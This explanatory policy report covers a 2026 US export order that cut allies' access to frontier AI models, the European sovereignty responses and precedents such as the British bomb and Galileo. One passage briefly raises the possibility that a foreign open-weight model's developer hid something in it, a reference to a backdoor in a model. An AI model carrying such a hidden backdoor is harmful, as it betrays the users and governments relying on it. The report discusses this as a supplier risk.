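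The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. According to Xinhua's vaguer account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

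According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to define a major operation and decide how much a human must do, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets has little control over the decision.

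The promise resembles one that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 promise was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. Both promises were easy to make, since neither country is likely to want a machine that can start a war without permission. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. For now the two governments are bargaining over how to avoid accidents while they continue to race.

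## How allies respond when access can be cut off

China had planned for years for the possibility that Washington might stop selling to it, but America's allies mostly had not, because they expected to buy the best American models as soon as they went on sale. The order of 12 June 2026 cut off their access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Older models kept working, but allied governments now had to decide how much to spend to avoid another interruption.

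### Five ways to live with a powerful supplier

An ally can simply accept the risk that its partner will cut it off. Until that happens, the ally loses nothing and gets excellent models without paying to develop them. Accepting the risk is sensible if cut-offs are likely to be rare and short, and if older models or another company's products can fill in.

An ally can also bargain for guaranteed access in return for purchases, raw materials or support against a rival. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because an American company must obey an export order whatever it has promised its customers. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, and it would be credible only if the government would lose something by breaking it. A guarantee with an exception for national security would not have protected an ally from the June order, which cited national security.

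Several allies can instead pool their money, chips and researchers, much as France and West Germany did to start Airbus. Each pays less than it would alone, but they have to agree on who hosts the computers and who gets the contracts, and each then depends on the others. The plan becomes credible once members have put in enough money that they would lose a lot by leaving.

Building frontier AI alone gives an ally the most control but costs the most. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, the economics columnist Soumaya Keynes mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for a European frontier model and suggests the idea is unrealistic. Only one of the 64 top language models is European. A European developer would also need American-designed chips for its data centres, so it would still need the US government's permission to expand.

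Finally, an ally can use the rival's technology. Chinese open-weight models are cheap, and a downloaded copy can't be cut off. But a model trained under Chinese rules may give slanted answers about politics, its developer could have hidden something in it, and the next version may not be open. The option is credible for a software firm that needs a coding assistant, but much less so for a defence ministry.

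The right choice depends largely on what kind of cut-off a government fears. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that losing frontier models costs a country €200 million a day, and that it expects one 18-day interruption every three years, for an average loss of €1.2 billion a year. A backup model that could do three quarters of the work would save €900 million a year, so it would be worth buying for anything less than that. Spending €800 billion would be far too much. But a year-long cut-off would cost €73 billion, and a government that feared a lasting break with Washington, or threats during a war, could reasonably spend far more than €900 million a year. People who agree about what happened in June can therefore disagree about what to do next, because they fear different kinds of cut-off.

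### What allied leaders said

The European Commission's first response was mild. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode further illustrated why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added, according to Techstrong.it.

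British politicians tended to treat this as a problem of national capability. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, calling AI capability the central question for national security and defence. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain's regulators for putting safety ahead of building a competitive industry. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off.

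The French reaction was sharper and came from nearly every party. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists calls for AI sovereignty from Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally. France elects a president in 2027, so its candidates had a reason to sound alarmed. Macron promoted joint work on AI with India. Outside France, Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for AI sovereignty, and the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

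Europeans disagreed about whether the order was a "kill switch", the popular name for a foreign government's power to turn off a service. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, said the threat had now become real. It cited two earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him.

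The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replied that nobody should read the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about Washington's intention in June, since the order covered every foreigner, Americans lost the models too, and *Fortune* suggested that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreign users. But a government planning for the next crisis also has to consider what Washington could do.

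The council also pointed out that an American company can switch off its service even if the computers are in France, which many sovereignty plans overlook. A data centre on French soil therefore protects French users only if it runs a model that the French control. The council wanted public buyers to favour European suppliers and governments to reserve some of their computing power for European frontier research.

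The cybersecurity specialists who wrote to the government in June objected to the order because they wanted access to the American models restored, whereas many politicians wanted to depend on those models less. The specialists' open letter had more than 100 signatories within a week of the order, including experts from allied countries, according to the German Marshall Fund. Leading critics called the order self-defeating because it pushed allies away and weakened their common defence.

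### What governments and companies have done

By early December 2026, Europe had produced more proposals than computing power.

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposals under negotiation | Agreement between Parliament and the member states |
| Seven AI "gigafactories" | Legal framework adopted, call for bids opened on 30 July | Working data centres |
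| Equity fund of about €50 billion | Proposed | A budget, and a start planned for 2028 |
| Aid for chip start-ups | €525 million announced in November | Enough money to affect the frontier |
| Mythos 5 for the EU's cyber agency | Testing since September | The newer Mythos 5.1 |
| Replacement of Palantir by French and German intelligence agencies | New suppliers chosen | A European substitute for frontier models |

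The Commission proposed the largest item on the list, its Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before Washington acted, so it was not a response to the order. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) describes four parts: a new law on chips, the Cloud and AI Development Act, a strategy for open-source software, and a plan for AI in energy. The package reflects a long-standing worry about dependence on foreign technology. Europe gets more than 80 per cent of its digital products and services from outside the EU and makes less than 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors.

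The Commission hopes for about €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years, but has not settled who will pay. That averages $49 billion a year, about a sixth of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. The package would also leave most public buying open to foreign suppliers. Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for a European technology industry, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

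The June order may have helped the legislation along, but progress is still slow. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the act as a proposal on 18 November. A week earlier, Parliament's two lead negotiators had presented a draft report. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they want common standards and accredited auditors to prevent "sovereignty washing", in which a provider sells a service as sovereign when it is not.

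The gigafactories, large data centres for training AI, are further along. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the start of bidding. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion article from a digital policy group, cites the Commission's estimate that each will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Seven would cost at least €28 billion to €35 billion, but the Commission intends the call to raise €20 billion from public and private sources. Europe also agreed in its trade deal with Washington to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, so the gigafactories may well deepen its dependence on those chips even as they reduce its dependence in other ways.

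The proposed equity fund would buy stakes in AI and quantum computing companies. CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum to Close Gap*, which relays AFP, notes that the proposal doesn't mention €50 billion or set a fixed budget. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says the Commission hopes to attract up to €6 of private money for each public euro. At that rate, governments would need to provide only about €7 billion of the €50 billion. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that €50 billion was a tenth of what full technological sovereignty would cost.

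National governments have been trying to get companies to work together. At a meeting in Paris, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, promoted joint projects among eight large groups, including the French AI developer Mistral and ASML, which makes chip-making machines. Lebanon 24's *أوروبا تطلق مبادرات مشتركة لتعزيز حضورها في سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 80 companies put forward about 30 projects worth more than $3.25 billion in total. This is a useful amount for chip design or industrial robots, but less than the Commission's estimated cost of one gigafactory.

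Europe has made its clearest practical gain by bargaining. In late May, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. The two sides argued for months over the terms of access, and the June order complicated the talks. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly did not get 5.1 either, although it had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original.

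In the meantime, ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models. By September these included GPT-6 Astra, as Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* reports. A second American supplier protects an agency well against a dispute between Washington and one company, but not against a decision by Washington to restrict both.

Some buyers have changed suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data analysis company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French firm, and its German counterpart has also moved away from Palantir. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* links the French decision to the June order. The announcement came less than three weeks after the order, which is hardly enough time for an intelligence agency to choose and test new software, so the order probably strengthened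 an existing plan. The same article quotes the security executive Alex Stamos saying that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. Such contracts are the cheapest response to a short cut-off, and companies can sign them without waiting for a parliament to act.

### Joining Washington's supply-chain group

On 23 June, eleven days after the order, the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other inputs for AI. The United States had launched it in December 2025, partly to reduce its partners' reliance on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and Australia were already members. Estonia became an observer on 25 June, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

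Europe had decided both to work with Washington and to rely on it less before it lost access to Fable 5. Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026) shows that EU ambassadors approved membership on 3 June, the same day that the Commission published its sovereignty package. The order changed neither decision, so the dates do not support the view that allies complained in public and then gave in.

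France had been the main doubter. It held up the Commission's negotiating mandate in March, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that France also described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. Critics feared that Europe would end up following American export rules. Supporters answered that Europe makes too few advanced chips to manage alone and would have more influence over the rules as a member. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join.

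Joining Pax Silica commits a country to very little. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that the Commission confirmed with the State Department that the declaration is not legally binding. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reports that the group so far rests on declarations of principle. The State Department has set aside $250 million in foreign aid for critical minerals, according to SupplyChainBrain's *EU Signs Onto 'Pax Silica' AI Supply Chain Initiative*. Neither the declarations nor the funding guarantees any member access to a frontier model.

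Jacob Helberg, the American official who created Pax Silica, presents it as an alternative to "digital sovereignty", which he thinks leads countries to pay for inefficient copies of what their partners already have (XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*). His economic argument is good if members can rely on one another's supplies, but the June order gave them a reason to doubt that they can. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) claims instead that membership will contribute to Europe's sovereignty. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't", which would benefit Cohere.

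### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

Many of the politicians who reacted in June assumed that denying allies a technology leads them to develop their own. Three earlier American restrictions, the first on atomic weapons, offer some evidence on this.

Britain merged its wartime atomic research into the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep cooperating after the war. Congress knew almost nothing about this promise. In August 1946 it passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the US government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. By the time Churchill returned to office in 1951, the programme had cost nearly £100 million, a sum the previous government had largely concealed from Parliament. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952.

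The effort eventually restored Britain's access. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the next year Congress relaxed the law and the two governments agreed to share weapon designs. An ally that can manage without its partner seems to get better terms, although the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington more eager to pool scientific work with its allies. Britain soon came to rely on the United States for missiles. In December 1962 it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles, and its nuclear submarines still carry American missiles.

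The McMahon Act was only one cause of the British bomb. In December 1945, eight months before the act passed, ministers had approved a reactor for making plutonium. They wanted Britain to remain a great power and feared that American troops would leave Europe. British scientists had also worked at Los Alamos and remembered much of what they had learned there. The act cut off Canada too, which had uranium, trained scientists and a working reactor but never built a bomb.

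### GPS and Galileo

The American military built the GPS satellite navigation system and let civilians use a deliberately blurred signal, with errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the blurring in May 2000, but the military could still deny the signal in a particular region. EU transport ministers approved a rival system, Galileo, in March 2002, despite objections from the Pentagon, which worried that Galileo's signals would interfere with its own.

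Galileo was supposed to work by 2008. The private investors who were meant to share the cost could not agree on terms, and in 2007 the EU decided to pay for it from public funds. The first services began in December 2016, nearly 15 years after the ministers' decision, and the system has cost more than €10 billion. It now works well, and ordinary phones use it together with GPS. The EU and the United States had agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible, so the United States gained a backup for GPS.

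Europeans feared losing access to GPS, but no cut-off had occurred. The United States had never singled them out, and it improved the civilian signal almost two years before Europe approved Galileo. European governments also wanted work for their space companies and a civilian operator that airlines could hold to account. Galileo is therefore good evidence that allies will pay to protect themselves against a possible cut-off, but weaker evidence that an actual cut-off causes them to do so.

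Britain later faced a similar choice when it lost its place in Galileo's secure service for governments because of Brexit. It planned its own satellites at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, then dropped the plan in 2020. Because Britain could still use GPS, an independent system looked like poor value.

### The 1999 satellite rules

American companies dominated the market for commercial satellites in the 1990s. After two of them helped Chinese officials investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved satellites onto the list of controlled munitions, effective March 1999. Manufacturers then needed State Department permission even to discuss technical details with customers in friendly countries. According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to around 40 per cent in the mid-2000s.

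European manufacturers took advantage of the American export rules. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, advertised a satellite with no controlled American parts, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. Congress accepted in 2013 that the rules had gone too far, and most commercial satellites were removed from the munitions list the following year.

American companies probably lost some sales because of the rules, but the fall in their market share overstates the damage. Their share was unusually high in the late 1990s because they had just built most of the satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two huge telephone networks. Both networks then went bankrupt, and the telecommunications crash reduced demand everywhere. European companies were also already good at making satellites and had government support. Independence from American parts was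 harder to achieve than it had seemed. Thales ended its special product line in 2013, after American officials found that it contained controlled electronic components.

### How well the precedents fit AI

Denying an ally access seems to speed up its independence when it already has skilled people, money and another reason to want the technology. The European Union has good researchers and strong political reasons to act, but it lacks computing power and has committed little of the money needed. Its position in frontier AI is weaker than Britain's was in atomic research in 1946.

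Rapid progress also makes frontier AI harder for allies to copy than nuclear weapons were. Britain took almost six years from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, and the bomb was still useful when it arrived. Frontier models lose their value so quickly that an ally that reached today's standard in six years would be far behind. It would have to keep spending to stay close to the frontier.

The satellite case may be the best guide to what companies will do. Customers changed suppliers fairly quickly because competent competitors already existed. Chinese open-weight models and Mistral's models now offer a similar alternative. The German Marshall Fund expects none of the Chinese models to match Mythos 5 soon, so the customers most likely to switch are those who don't need the best model.

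### Washington's case for selective access

The American government can give good reasons for not sharing its strongest models with every ally at once. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous in the weeks before anyone has fixed those flaws, so it makes sense to start with the organisations that maintain the most widely used programs. Each additional user also increases the risk of a leak. Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. If each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance a year of letting a spy use its account, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 53 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for 15 organisations.

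This argument supports a short delay better than a long exclusion. A stolen password would not give a spy the weights, and Anthropic could cancel the account. An organisation's nationality is also a poor guide to how careful it is.

Washington's other reasons are about bargaining. According to Axios, the administration values allies for how they can help America win the AI race. President Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. On this view, allies who did not pay to develop frontier AI have no claim to it, and access is a fair reward for buying American chips or joining American controls on China. European officials, too, want access on their own terms. Regnier said the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation".

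Restricting allies' access harms the United States mainly because its own security depends on foreign defenders. American and European hospitals run much of the same software, so a flaw found in Paris can lead to a repair in Ohio. Criminals can also use a badly protected European network to attack an American one. ENISA first tested Mythos more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Its staff could not use Mythos to look for flaws during that time, and nobody has published an estimate of what they would have found.

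Selective access may also reduce Washington's influence. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. The United States needs foreign officials to enforce its chip rules, who may be less willing to do so if Washington treats their agencies as a risk. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that partners apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed".

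The loss of influence is still mostly a forecast. Allies kept buying American models after June, and several joined Pax Silica. Washington would probably keep most of its influence after one short cut-off. A second cut-off, or a long wait for each new version of Mythos, would make it much easier for European politicians to justify the cost of alternatives.

### What allies could withhold

Allies control several things that American AI companies need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany's Zeiss supplies their mirrors. Japanese companies supply much of the world's silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the processors themselves.

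These supplies give allies leverage in a long negotiation but little protection in a sudden crisis. Washington can cut off a model in an afternoon. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had, and American AI companies might not notice for a year or more. A halt to Korean memory exports would hurt sooner, but it would also hurt Korea's largest companies, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defense.

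The Dutch threat has another weakness. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, and Washington could block their export in reply. Because each side can do the other serious harm, an open trade war is unlikely and allies can make smaller demands. They could reasonably ask for advance notice of any restriction, and for their cyber agencies to keep access while others lose it.

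An ally that restricted supplies to gain leverage would also risk weakening that leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chip makers needed. The South Korean factories kept running, and their suppliers began making more hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, at home. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, its exporters had lost business in South Korea.
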